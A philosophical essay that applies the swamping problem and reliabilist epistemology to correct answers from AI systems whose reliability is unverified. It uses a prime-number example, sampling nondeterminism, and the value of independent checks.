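# Epistemic credit for correct answers from AI systems that are reliable but unverified

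## The question, and four ways an AI system can be right

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable to hold. One of its oldest problems is whether someone who gets the right answer through competence is any better off than someone who gets it by luck. The same problem now arises with AI systems. People get correct answers from them every day, usually without testing the answers, and often without much evidence of how dependable the system is on that kind of question. Whether such an answer is worth more than a lucky guess is a question about *epistemic value*, which is worth from the standpoint of getting at the truth, apart from any practical use.

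An example from arithmetic helps here. A prime is a whole number above 1 that nothing divides evenly except 1 and itself. Someone gives an AI system a 12-digit number and asks whether it is prime. The number is prime, and the system answers "prime". That could have come about in at least four ways:

1. The system is reliable on such questions, and tests have established that it is.
2. The system is equally reliable, but nobody has established it.
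3. The system guessed.
4. The system guessed, and a separate computation then confirmed the answer.

A guess is an answer that depends on the number's divisors no more than a coin toss does. A *reliable process* is a way of producing answers that are mostly correct over a stated range of questions. The range matters even in this small example. Only about one 12-digit number in 27 is prime, so a program that always printed "composite" would be right about 96% of 12-digit numbers and wrong about every prime.

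Version 3 has a close real precedent. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 questions such as "Is 19997 a prime number?", and the June version did far worse than the March one. But all 500 numbers in their test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". A system that habitually answers "prime" will score well on a test that contains only primes, whether or not it can identify them. Later figures complicate this a little. In *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that the March version told primes from composites with 84% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with pure guessing,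 and the June version with 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Newer models have replaced both, and a current system that can run code may execute a primality test, but the example needs only a kind of question that a system could get right either by habit or by working out the answer.

### Two meanings of "unverified"

An answer is *checked* when someone has tested that particular answer by a method other than the one that produced it. A system's reliability is *established* when someone has good evidence that the system is reliable. People use "unverified" to mean either that an answer hasn't been checked or that a system's reliability hasn't been established.

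| Version | Reliable process? | Reliability established? | Answer checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | nothing to establish | no |
| 4 | no | nothing to establish | yes |

Version 2 is the awkward case because the system is reliable, but nobody has tested the answer or has good evidence about the system.

The answer is easy to check in this case. A composite number of 12 digits must have a prime factor below a million, so a computer can simply try all 78,498 primes in that range. For much longer numbers, people often use faster tests with a weaker guarantee. Schoof's *Four primality testing algorithms* (2008) describes one that very probably detects a composite number, while a number that passes is "merely likely to be prime". Repeating the main step makes the chance of error as small as one likes. A check can therefore fall short of proof,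 but it must use a different method, so asking the same system again doesn't count.

A well-known human case, if it happened, comes from Sacks's *The Man Who Mistook His Wife For a Hat*, which describes twins in a state hospital in 1966 who swapped six-figure numbers for pleasure. Sacks looked the numbers up in a book of primes and found every one there. Then one twin produced a twelve-figure number, longer than anything in the book, and Sacks "had no way of checking this". Their record covered only six-figure numbers. The story is in doubt. Yamaguchi (2006) wrote to a journal editor about its authenticity. A complete table of primes up to ten figures would need some 455 million entries. Cowen (2025) also relays Rachel Aviv's finding in *The New Yorker* that Sacks significantly embellished many of the case studies.

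### The answer, the system and the user's belief

It also matters whether one is assessing the answer, the system or the user's belief. The answer is correct in all four versions, but the system is good in versions 1 and 2 and useless in the other two. The user's belief has to be assessed separately because, in version 4, it can rest on different grounds. If the user waits for the separate computation, their belief that the number is prime is based on a sound method, however bad the system was. A user who believes the first output at once and never hears about the computation is relying only on a guess.

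Tests of AI systems mostly grade answers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises them for checking whether outputs look right rather than how they were produced. It argues that even a response that "happens to be correct" can do harm if it teaches people to mistake fluent text for warranted belief. This objection is partly about the system and partly about its users, and it doesn't dispute that the answer is correct.

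Researchers treat it as an open question whether the system itself *believes* that the number is prime. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave language models different kinds of evidence and recorded their confidence, which was high with true evidence and lower with irrelevant evidence. With conflicting evidence the models responded inconsistently, contrary to what Bayesian theories of rational belief assume. One can assess the system's reliability without settling whether it has beliefs. The philosopher David Armstrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, and one can check a thermometer's accuracy without asking whether it has a mind.

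### The road to Larissa

The question of what competence adds to being right goes back to Plato's *Meno*. In Lamb's 1924 translation, Socrates imagines one man who knows the way to Larissa and another who has never been there but has a right opinion about the road. Either man will get there, and either can guide others. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the right way, while the man with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates answers that a man whose opinion is always right will always be right. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than right opinion.

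Philosophers call this the Meno problem. Meno appeals to something like reliability, or how the two men would do over many journeys. Socrates answers by considering only cases where the opinion is true. The modern *swamping argument*, that reliability adds no value to a belief or answer that is already true, works in much the same way.

Plato's own solution uses a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues ran away unless their owner tied them up. True opinions, he says, likewise do nothing but good while they stay, but they tend not to stay until one ties them down with "causal reasoning" (Lamb's translation) or "an account of the reason why" (the translation in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Text Analysis Presentation*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road that at first seems to lead in the wrong direction. A traveller with mere true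 belief may lose confidence there, while one who knows the way is less likely to. Similarly, someone whose only ground for believing that a number is prime is a single output may well drop the belief if a second run returns "composite", but someone who has watched every division leave a remainder will not.

But this tether is a reason that the knower has, and reliability doesn't require one. A thoroughly tested system that prints one correct word has given no explanation of why it is correct. Plato recognized sources like this. His Socrates describes soothsayers who say many true things when inspired but know nothing of what they are saying.

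### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, dropped the demand for an account. In the simplest form of the resulting view, *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Goldman arrived at this view by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, hunches, guesswork and hasty generalisation all produce a large share of errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly truths. The process needn't be perfect, so a justified belief can turn out false, and Goldman thought it a mistake to expect a precise threshold for reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* distinguishes this view from a related view about knowledge, in which a person knows something when they have a true belief that a reliable process formed.

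By a process Goldman means a type, a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, since only a type can have a statistical property such as being right 80% of the time. And the believer need not know that the process is reliable. People often forget the evidence that first convinced them of something, and on Goldman's view the belief can remain justified through memory even when they could no longer defend it. (Critics object that reliability which the believer has no evidence of cannot justify anything.)

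One of Goldman's cases is almost exactly like the prime number example. Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth, but only because of confused reasoning or a hasty conjecture. Mathematical truths hold necessarily, so the belief could not have been false, but it is plainly unjustified. The 12-digit number is also necessarily prime, so if a guess about it is lucky, the luck must lie in how the answer came about.

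Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the belief-forming process, which leaves out AI systems. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) extends his principle to computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results when the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time, so their belief is justified by the machine's reliability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes the same approach to people working with AI, and counts the reliability of the computation as a defeasible reason to rely on its output, meaning one that further evidence can overturn.

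### Why the same question can get two answers

In a language model, the process results from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main stages. During pre-training, developers expose a neural network to an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections when the network makes mistakes. During post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, outputs they can verify as correct. Many systems also learn to write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before a final answer. Nobody needs to write in a rule for recognising primes at any stage. Whatever the model does with a 12-digit number results from all those adjustments.

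At each step, the model computes a set of probabilities for the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called *sampling*, and it is the main reason why one run can end in "prime" and the next in "composite". Runs that give the same answer can also differ in the steps they show. In a transcript quoted by AI as Normal Technology, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered the question about 19,997 by listing the possible divisors and asserting that none of them worked. In a run in the appendix to *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, the model wrote out a quotient for one divisor after another and got several wrong (19,997 divided by 23 is about 869.43, but the model gave 869.87). Both runs reached the correct answer.

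Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always choose the most probable token. This should remove the variation, but often doesn't. He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Once the team removed that dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. The variation hardly matters for a question about Feynman's birthplace, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models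 that reason at length, a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and change the model's accuracy.

A model might answer "prime" in 90 runs out of 100 for a given number, and the user will ordinarily see only one run. Suppose the answer in that run is correct. From the standpoint of truth, is a correct answer from a reliable system worth more than a correct guess? If so, is it still worth more once a separate computation confirms the answer, or is the guess in version 4 then just as good? If the success deserves credit, meaning that some ability explains it, does that ability belong to the model, the people who trained it, or the user who chose to ask it? What would make a single run lucky, when every run is partly random and the number is necessarily prime? In version 2, where the system is exactly as good as in version 1 but nobody has the evidence to show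 it, is a user who believes the answer justified or merely fortunate?

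## Does reliability add value to an answer that is already correct?

In version 1 of the prime-number example, a reliable and well-tested system answers "prime", and in version 3 a system guesses "prime". Both answers are correct, so someone who only wanted to know whether the number is prime gets what they wanted either way. Since the 1990s, several epistemologists have argued that the reliability of a source adds nothing to the value of an answer that is already correct. They were writing about human beliefs, but their argument applies almost unchanged to a system's outputs.

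### The swamping argument

Swinburne (1999, quoted in Goldman and Olsson's 2009 *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*) granted that reliable processes are good to have because the beliefs they produce will probably be true. But if a belief is in fact true, he wrote, "I cannot see that it is any more worth having" because a reliable process produced it.

Zagzebski (2003) made the same point with an espresso machine. A bad machine sometimes makes a good cup, and if that cup tastes as good as one from a reliable machine, it is as good a cup. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, asks whether anyone would pay more for one of two identical, delicious cups because a reliable machine had made it. People care about reliable coffee machines because they care about good coffee, and once they have it, they have no further reason to care how it was made.

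Pritchard also sets the reasoning out in steps. For answers, it goes like this:

1. Reliability is valuable only as a means to correct answers (the *instrumental premise*).
2. If something is valuable only as a means to some good, and that good is already there, it adds no further value (the *swamping premise*).
3. So a correct answer from a reliable source is worth no more than a correct answer from an unreliable one.

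If knowledge is just true belief from a reliable process, it also follows that knowledge is worth no more than a lucky true belief. Most reliabilists can avoid this conclusion because they add a condition on knowledge that excludes certain kinds of luck. That condition doesn't answer the argument about the prime number. The system in version 1 is better than the one in version 3, and it would be right about many more numbers. But both systems correctly printed "prime" for this number, so on this argument their answers have the same epistemic value.

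The instrumental premise comes from *veritism*, the view that true belief is the only basic epistemic good and that everything else matters epistemically because of its relation to truth. Goldman is both a reliabilist and a veritist, which made him the main target. But Olsson (2007), in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, points out that the argument works equally well against theories on which justification consists of good reasons. If good reasons matter only because they make truth likelier, they add nothing to a belief that is already true. Similarly, if the system in version 1 had printed a valid derivation along with its correct answer, the derivation would add nothing if it mattered only as a means to a correct answer. A veritist therefore seems forced to say that a lucky guess is epistemically as good as the best-supported answer anyone could give.

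Kvanvig (2003) reached the same conclusion by a slightly different route. If a painting is beautiful, he argued, it gains no beauty from also being likely to be beautiful, and a true belief gains nothing from also being likely to be true. Goldman and Olsson found two faults in this. One is that being likely to be true isn't the same as having a reliable source. They imagine a heavy smoker who learns from tea leaves that he will get lung cancer. His belief may well be likely to be true, but reading tea leaves is still an unreliable process. (Likewise, a coin toss that comes out "composite" for a random 12-digit number is probably right, but it is still only a coin toss.)

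The other fault is that Kvanvig's principle, as he stated it, wrongly treats some added value as double counting. A bank certificate for a lump of gold has value only because of the gold, so someone who owns both isn't twice as rich. A lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $1,000 also gets all its value from the value of money, but having $1,000 and the ticket is better than having $1,000 alone, because the ticket is a chance at *different* money. Whether reliability is more like the certificate or the ticket matters a great deal to Goldman and Olsson's own reply.

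### Would justification ever be worth anything?

Carter and Jarvis (2012) tried to show that the swamping premise proves far too much. *In Defence of Swamping* (Dutant 2013) explains their argument with a lottery for a boat. Before the draw, the winning ticket is a means to owning the boat. Once the winner has the boat, the ticket adds no value, as the swamping premise implies. But a losing ticket adds no value after the draw either, since having a losing ticket and no boat is no better than having no boat.

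Every belief is either true or false. If a belief is true, then by the swamping premise its justification adds no value. If it is false, its justification is like the losing ticket and again adds none. So justification never adds value to any belief, a conclusion Carter and Jarvis found absurd. In the prime-number case, the system's reliability would add nothing to any of its answers, correct or wrong.

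They and Rubin also offered counterexamples. One is a losing ticket whose owner hasn't yet heard the result, which they say is still worth something to the owner. Dutant replies that it only appears to be, since the owner wouldn't complain that being told the result had destroyed the ticket's value. Another is a pleasant house that its owners also maintain well. Maintenance matters only as a means to a pleasant house, yet a house that is already pleasant seems better if it is also well maintained. Dutant answers that today's maintenance is a means to the house being pleasant tomorrow, which is a good that doesn't exist yet. He restates the swamping premise to specify times, so that a means adds nothing to the particular good, at the particular time, that it was a means to.

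I find that restatement convincing, and it also exposes a gap in the argument that justification would be worthless. That argument works only if justification can only be a means to the truth of the belief it justifies, at that time. Someone who thinks justification also helps with later beliefs can accept the swamping premise and reject the absurd conclusion that justification is worthless.

Dutant isn't sure that the conclusion is absurd, though. He considers a case from Firth in which a demon rewards a person with four hundred good beliefs for every false belief about pelicans. The false beliefs are a very efficient means to good ones, but they still don't seem epistemically good, so perhaps nothing is epistemically good merely as a means.

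Sylvan (2018), in *Veritism Unswamped*, also accepts that a source's reliability doesn't make a bad result better. If someone's coffee is vile, it is no comfort to hear that the machine is normally excellent. Likewise, it seems to me that the system's 95% record elsewhere doesn't improve a wrong answer about a prime number. Sylvan thinks the problem is the instrumental premise that justification is valuable as a means, or as the product of a good means. Only someone who assumes this has to conclude that justification never adds anything.

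Both halves of Carter and Jarvis's argument go against ordinary judgement. In *Veritism, Epistemic Risk, and the Swamping Problem*, Pettigrew describes the problem as a conflict between veritism and two intuitions, that a justified belief is better than an unjustified one when both are true, and that it is also better when both are false. He defends veritism using decision theory, where a principle that closely resembles the swamping premise holds that once an outcome has come about, the chance it had beforehand makes no difference to its value.

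### Value that something doesn't have as a means

Sylvan's own solution keeps truth as the only basic epistemic good but drops the idea that everything else must be good as a means to it. Appreciating a beautiful thing, for example, is good because it is a fitting response to something good, even though it doesn't create more beauty. In his moral example, Alice helps people because she values helping them, while Beatrice gives the same help as a publicity stunt. Alice's act is better because it expresses her concern for something good. Sylvan thinks that a justified belief is better than a lucky one in the same way, because it expresses a disposition to believe things only when they are likely to be true, and that disposition is a way of valuing accuracy.

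This rescues less than one might expect. Sylvan agrees that having a reliable source does not, *as such*, make a true belief better. A Rolex watch may be worth more than an identical Casio, but that is because of its status and resale value, and he thinks that without those it would be irrational to prefer it. The extra value of a justified belief comes from the concern for accuracy that it manifests. In the prime-number example, a user in version 1 who relies on the system because tests support it shows such concern. A user in version 2 has an equally reliable system, but if they would have believed any confident output, their belief doesn't manifest much concern for accuracy. So on Sylvan's account, as I'd apply it, the extra value depends on how the user came to trust the system, and two equally reliable systems can leave their users differently placed. (He understands "valuing" broadly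 enough to include mere dispositions, so one can't exclude the system itself just because it lacks feelings. But his account is about believers, and it's an open question whether a model is one.)

Sosa, in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, gives another reason to doubt the instrumental premise. Imagine that Big Brother brainwashes everyone into believing the whole *Encyclopedia Britannica*, which happens to contain no errors. This would give people a vast number of true beliefs, but Sosa thinks it wouldn't be wholly good, even epistemically. Veritists who measure everything by how much truth it promotes have difficulty explaining why.

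One can also give up veritism. A philosopher who values achievements for their own sake can say that reaching the truth through ability is better than stumbling on it. Bjelde's *All swamping, no problem* (2020) argues that, on a standard account of fundamental value, the swamping problem favours treating evidence, rather than truth, as the single basic epistemic good. But a defender of reliability would probably prefer a reply that doesn't require a new theory of value.

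### Goldman and Olsson's reply: more correct answers to come

Goldman and Olsson reply that reliability is like the lottery ticket, because a correct answer from a reliable source comes with a better chance of *other* correct answers. They imagine a driver following a navigation system to Larissa on a route with two forks. The system gives the right direction at the first fork, and the driver believes it. A reliable system will probably be right at the second fork too, but if the system was right by chance, the driver is more likely to get lost. The driver has a true belief at the first fork in both cases, but is better off with the reliable system. The extra value comes from truths the driver doesn't have yet, so adding it doesn't count the first truth twice.

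They call this the *conditional-probability solution* because it compares the probability of future true beliefs given a reliably produced true belief with their probability given a merely lucky one. Suppose system A correctly answers 95% of questions like the one about the 12-digit number, system B correctly answers 60%, and neither system's chance of being right depends on how its earlier answers turned out. If each system has just given a correct answer, the next answer will be right with probability 0.95 if it comes from A and 0.60 if it comes from B.

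These are objective probabilities, as Olsson (2009) stresses in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*. They describe the systems, whatever the user happens to know about them. The user's own probabilities can be quite different. Take a user who is dealing with either A or B, can't tell which, and starts at even odds. Before any answer arrives, the user should expect an accuracy of

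0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775.

Suppose the system answers one question and the user learns that the answer is correct. A is more likely than B to give a correct answer, so the user should now lean towards A:

P(system is A) = (0.5 × 0.95) / 0.775 ≈ 0.613.

The expected accuracy of the next answer is then

0.613 × 0.95 + 0.387 × 0.60 ≈ 0.815.

One correct answer has raised the user's estimate from 77.5% to about 81.5%. Ten in a row would raise it to just under 95%. But the user has to find out that the answers were correct, and if nobody has checked them, the estimate stays at 77.5%.

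Goldman and Olsson's reply doesn't require this updating. If the system is in fact A, the user has a 95% chance of a correct answer next time, even if they think it is 81.5%. So version 2, where nobody has established the system's reliability, has the extra value, as version 1 does. Olsson calls his approach to the value problem thoroughly externalist, since a creature can be more likely to reach the truth in future without being able to appreciate that it is.

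### When the model changes

The reply depends on four empirical assumptions, listed here with Goldman and Olsson's names in parentheses: similar questions will come up again (non-uniqueness), the method that answered the first one will still be available (cross-temporal access), the person will tend to use it again if nothing went wrong the first time (learning), and the method will be reliable for the later questions too (generality). If any of these assumptions is false, the extra value may be lost.

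They chose examples where all four usually hold. Drivers keep coming to forks in the road, and the navigation system stays in the car. The conditions are less likely to hold for an AI system that people use over the internet. Someone may need to know whether one particular number is prime and never ask such a question again, in which case A's 95% record on other numbers has no value to them. Pritchard mentions a more extreme case, a person who knows they have only a few moments to live. A user might also switch to another company's model, or the developer might withdraw the old one.

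Updates are a more awkward case because a system can change while keeping its name. A user who got a correct answer from GPT-4 in March 2023 and came back in June would have found a version with the same name that was now about as accurate as a coin toss at telling primes from composites. If "the method" means the March version, access failed; if it means asking GPT-4, access held but generality failed. On either reading, the March version's reliability was not a reason to trust the June answers.

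The chance of an update can reduce the extra value without eliminating it. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer will replace the system before the next question, and that the replacement will be 80% accurate whichever system it replaces. A user who starts with A then has an 87.5% chance of a correct next answer, and a user who starts with B has a 70% chance, so the gap halves from 35 percentage points to 17.5. If replacement is certain, the gap disappears, and a user who got a correct answer from A is no more likely to get another than a user who got one from B. Someone who keeps a copy of an open model on their own computer can avoid the problem, as long as they keep using it for the same kind of question.

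Goldman and Olsson accept that the extra value is not always there. "Birds fly" is a good generalisation even though a bird with oil on its feathers can't, and they think "knowledge is more valuable than true belief" is a generalisation of the same kind. According to a summary of Kvanvig (2010), *The Swamping Problem Redux*, he objects that their reply relies on contingent facts about the future, when the value of knowledge should come from what knowledge necessarily is. I think Goldman and Olsson have the stronger position on ordinary knowledge, since few people would insist that knowledge is better in every possible case. But a defence of what is *normally* true needs evidence about what is normal. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023) concede in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* that the original paper didn't provide that evidence in detail.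 They interpret the four assumptions as describing how an organism is epistemically adapted to its environment. That makes sense for eyesight and memory, which tend to stay with an animal for years. It gives much less support to the idea that an AI model will meet the same conditions, because someone can replace the model overnight.

Jäger objects to the learning assumption. Goldman and Olsson had written that after one success the driver has "reason to believe" the system will work again and decides to rely on it. This seems to require people to reflect on their sources, a requirement reliabilists wanted to avoid. Olsson answers that "using" a method need not involve reflection, and compares it to a cat using its teeth to clean its claws. Olsson and Jönsson (2011), in *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs*, later granted that some of Jäger's concerns were legitimate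 but didn't think they made the solution less plausible. The unreflective reading is plausible for chatbots, since people do return to them out of habit. But people would return to B as readily as to A if they never discovered B's errors, and they may well not discover an error about a 12-digit number.

### The answer or its source?

Even where all four assumptions hold, the extra value may belong to the system rather than to its answer. Pritchard agrees that a reliable espresso machine is worth more because it will make more good coffee, but that doesn't show that a particular good cup is any better. Similarly, A's 95% accuracy on future questions is a reason to prefer A to B, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to prefer A's correct answer to B's.

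A Harvard course handout from 2011, *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a cup of coffee that happens to be five feet from a Vermeer. The coffee and the painting together are worth far more than another cup alone, but nobody would say the coffee is better for being near the painting.

Olsson distinguishes two comparisons. We can compare two beliefs, as we would two cups, or two states of affairs: believing something truly through a reliable process and believing it truly through an unreliable one. He thinks neither comparison is clearly more fundamental. His solution doesn't dispute that the *belief* gains no value from its reliable origin, but holds that the state of having acquired it that way does gain value. This seems to me a fair defence of reliabilism about knowledge, since knowing is a state a person is in. On the question about versions 1 and 3, however, it comes close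 to a concession, because a user with a correct answer from a reliable system is in a better position than a user with a lucky guess, but the answer itself is no better.

After a wrong answer from A, the reliable system, the next answer is right with probability 0.95, just as it is after a correct one. So if the extra value is just the improved chance of later truths, a wrong answer from A has it too. Olsson replies that a wrong answer is more likely to cause trouble (the driver ends up in a dead end, say) and so to stop the person using the system again. He adds that a correct answer also has the value of being true, so it is still better overall. The second reply is surely right, but it leaves the answer's truth and the improved chance of later truths as separate benefits, and the source would provide that chance whether or not the answer was true.

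The Harvard handout raises a different worry, about whether *indicating* something good is enough to be valuable. If a cash machine prints a receipt showing a balance of a million dollars, the customer is more likely to have a million dollars, but the receipt doesn't help make them rich. Olsson agrees that a reliably acquired true belief usually doesn't cause later true beliefs, but he says it has *indicator value*, like a medical test result that is good because it shows that the patient is healthy. People welcome such results, but they want the health itself, and someone who is equally healthy but untested lacks only the good news.

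Horvath argues that even the claim about probabilities is usually false. People have several ways of finding things out, some reliable and some not. Suppose someone with good eyesight asks an unreliable informant and happens to get the truth. Their eyes still work, so Horvath sees no reason why their future beliefs should be less accurate than if they had looked for themselves. Similarly, a computer user with a tested primality program might get a lucky answer from an unreliable chatbot and would still have the program afterwards.

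Olsson replies that it matters which method the person actually used. The learning assumption implies that someone who asked the unreliable informant once and noticed nothing wrong will probably ask again. The computer user, too, may well keep asking the chatbot out of convenience. But the extra value then depends on the user's habits as much as on the system. If the user consulted the chatbot only because the program was down for an hour, the lucky answer has not reduced their chance of getting correct answers later.

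Kvanvig makes a more basic objection. Someone who only wants to find chocolate, he says, does as well with a list of shops that sell it as with a list of shops that both sell it and are likely to. Olsson thinks this begs the question because it ignores how a reliable list could be used next time. Kvanvig was not persuaded, and in the abstract of *The Swamping Problem Redux* he writes that adding one valuable thing to another doesn't always produce something more valuable, and that none of the recent attempts to escape the problem succeeds.

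Olsson also argues that reliability affects how long the first belief itself will last. Today's espresso was still good even if tomorrow's is awful, but if an unreliable navigation system later sends the driver down a road that stops in a field, the driver may start to doubt its earlier directions, including the correct ones. True beliefs from reliable sources are therefore more likely to survive, which is useful to anyone who has to act on them for a while. This gives some substance to Plato's idea of tying true opinions down, and it doesn't require the believer to have an explanation.

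Reliability helps the user keep the true belief that the number is prime only if the user remembers which answers came from the system and would find out about its later mistakes. If the user has confirmed by another method that the number is prime, there is no reason to drop that belief when the system gets a different number wrong. Dutant adds that stability can't be good in itself, since a stubborn person's true beliefs are very stable and no better for it.

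### Coming to value reliability for its own sake

Goldman preferred a different solution, which he and Olsson proposed in the same paper. People value good motives at first because they regularly lead to good actions. In time, people come to value a good motive for its own sake, even when it leads to nothing, and they think a good deed is better when it comes from a good motive than from a bad one. Goldman and Olsson suggest that reliable ways of forming beliefs have gained value in a similar way. People first valued them for the truths they produced, then came to value them for their own sake. This separate value can be added to the value of a true belief without double counting. Goldman and Olsson call this process *value autonomization*.

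The argument depends entirely on the step from valuing something as a means to valuing it for itself. Goldman and Olsson admit that people don't take this step with most useful things. People value taking aspirin because it regularly relieves headaches, but relief that comes from an aspirin is no better than relief that comes by itself. Goldman and Olsson need reliability to be like a good motive, which people value for itself, rather than like aspirin.

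Pritchard doubts that reliability is valuable for its own sake. He compares someone who thinks it is to a miser, who begins by valuing money for what it buys and ends up valuing it for itself. The miser really does value money this way, but that doesn't make money valuable for its own sake, and by a veritist's standards the same is true of reliability. Pritchard also thinks the comparison between reliability and good motives is misleading. A morally good action is good without qualification, so it's plausible that the motives behind it are too, but calling a belief good from an epistemic point of view is a much weaker claim.

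Goldman and Olsson anticipated part of this. They point out that philosophers' evidence about what is epistemically valuable consists largely of intuitions, and that a psychological account of where those intuitions come from is relevant to how much weight they deserve. That is a good point, but it can work against them. If people prefer the answer in version 1 because they have learned to admire reliable sources in general, that explains the preference without showing that the answer is worth more. Their proposal is also a psychological hypothesis that, as they acknowledge, nobody has tested rigorously.

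### Accepting the conclusion

Pritchard advises veritists to accept the swamping argument. Its premises are about epistemic value, so they imply only that knowledge is no more *epistemically* valuable than true belief. Knowledge can still be more valuable in other ways. It has many practical advantages over a lucky true belief, and a veritist can accept them because veritism is only a theory about what matters from the standpoint of truth. In the example, versions 1 and 3 are equal as far as the truth about this number is concerned, but a business that has to test thousands of numbers has good reason to pay for the system in version 1.

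Dutant also suggests that knowledge may have no greater epistemic value than true belief, and tries to explain why it seems to. He borrows a case from Piller. A lottery has taken place, but nobody has announced the result, and someone can take either a large pile of tickets or a small one for free. The winning ticket is in the small pile, so that pile is the better one to have. But the person should take the large pile, because as far as they know it is more likely to contain the winner. People easily conclude that an option is better because it is the one they should choose, and Dutant thinks they make this mistake when they call knowledge better than true belief.

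The two systems fit his case closely. A user who knows both systems' records and has one question should ask A. A may be wrong on this particular number and B right. B's answer would then have been the better one to get, but the user was still right to ask A.

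## What a reliable source is worth before and after an answer is checked

The user's reason for asking A would disappear if they already knew that both answers were correct. Brown (2012), in *The Utility of Knowledge*, bases an analysis of the swamping argument on this change in what the user knows. Philosophers tend to say that reliability stops mattering "once truth is in place", but it's unclear what "once" refers to, since a true belief is true from the moment someone forms it. Brown proposes that truth is in place when the person assessing the belief has learned that it is true.

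On this reading, reliability has *signatory value*, meaning that it is valuable as a sign of something else. Shoppers prefer yellow bananas to green ones because colour is their best guide to ripeness. Once they have tasted a banana, they no longer need its colour to tell whether it is ripe.

### Reliability as information

Brown works this out with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Assume, with the veritist, that only true beliefs matter, and that they all matter equally. The value of learning some fact X is then the amount by which X raises the expected number of true beliefs:

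u(X) = Σᵢ [p(Vᵢ | X) − p(Vᵢ)]

Here Vᵢ is the proposition that belief i is true, p(Vᵢ) is its probability beforehand, and p(Vᵢ | X) is its probability given X.

Suppose a user asks two questions of a system that could be A (95% accurate) or B (60% accurate), and initially considers each equally likely.

| What the user learns | Expected correct answers out of two |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.55 |
| The system is A | 1.90 |
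| The first answer is correct | 1.81 |
| The first answer is correct and the system is A | 1.95 |
| Both answers are correct | 2 |
| Both answers are correct and the system is A | 2 |

If the user had asked only one question, learning that the answer was correct would have brought the total to its maximum of 1, and learning that the answer came from A could not have raised it. Brown grants this point to the swamping argument. But with two questions, A's record still matters after the user has confirmed the first answer, because the second question is still open. So the conditional-probability reply works here, even for a veritist.

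The conditional-probability reply stops working when no question is left open, as the last two rows show. Brown imagines Dee and Dum, both now dead, who held exactly the same beliefs all their lives, every one of them true. Dee's came from an impeccable method and Dum's from something like an astrologer. Many people will feel that Dee's life was epistemically better, but a veritist has to call the two lives equal. Brown therefore judges the reply "only partially successful". This case hardly matters for an AI system, since someone who had confirmed every answer they would ever need would have no further use for the system.

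A defender of the swamping argument could object that Brown has changed the question from what a true belief is worth to how pleased someone should be to learn about it. That objection is fair, but it leaves the argument with little relevance to people who use AI systems. In versions 1 to 3 of the prime-number example, the user has an answer but doesn't know whether it is correct, so the system's reliability is worth a great deal to them.

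### How much a check is worth

Most checks fall somewhere between telling the user nothing and settling the matter. Let p be the source's success rate, and f the share of its wrong answers that pass the check. Assume that every right answer passes. Out of 10,000 answers from a source with p = 1%, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. If f is also 1%, then 99 of the wrong answers pass along with the 100 right ones, and an answer that has passed is right in 100 cases out of 199, or about half the time. In general,

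P(correct, given that it passed) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Source | No check | Check with f = 1% | Check with f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 1% | about 50% | about 99% |
| p = 95% | 95% | about 99.95% | about 99.9995% |

Checked answers from a source that is wrong 99 times in 100 can therefore be more reliable than unchecked answers from a source that is right 95% of the time. If the check passes only one in every 10,000 wrong answers, about 99% of the answers that pass are correct. With the weaker check, the figure is far below 95%.

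The table also shows that swamping is gradual. Without a check, the better source is 94 percentage points more likely to be right. The gap is about 50 points with the first check and less than one point with the second. Brown's case, where the user knows the answer is correct, is the limit in which f is zero.

So for someone who believes only answers that have passed the check, the reliability that matters is that of the generator and checker together. That is why the guess in version 4 does no harm to a user who waits for the separate computation. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes the practical case for using this arrangement, often called *generate-and-check*, in software. Kleppmann argues that language models are well suited to writing formal proofs because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense, since the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again.

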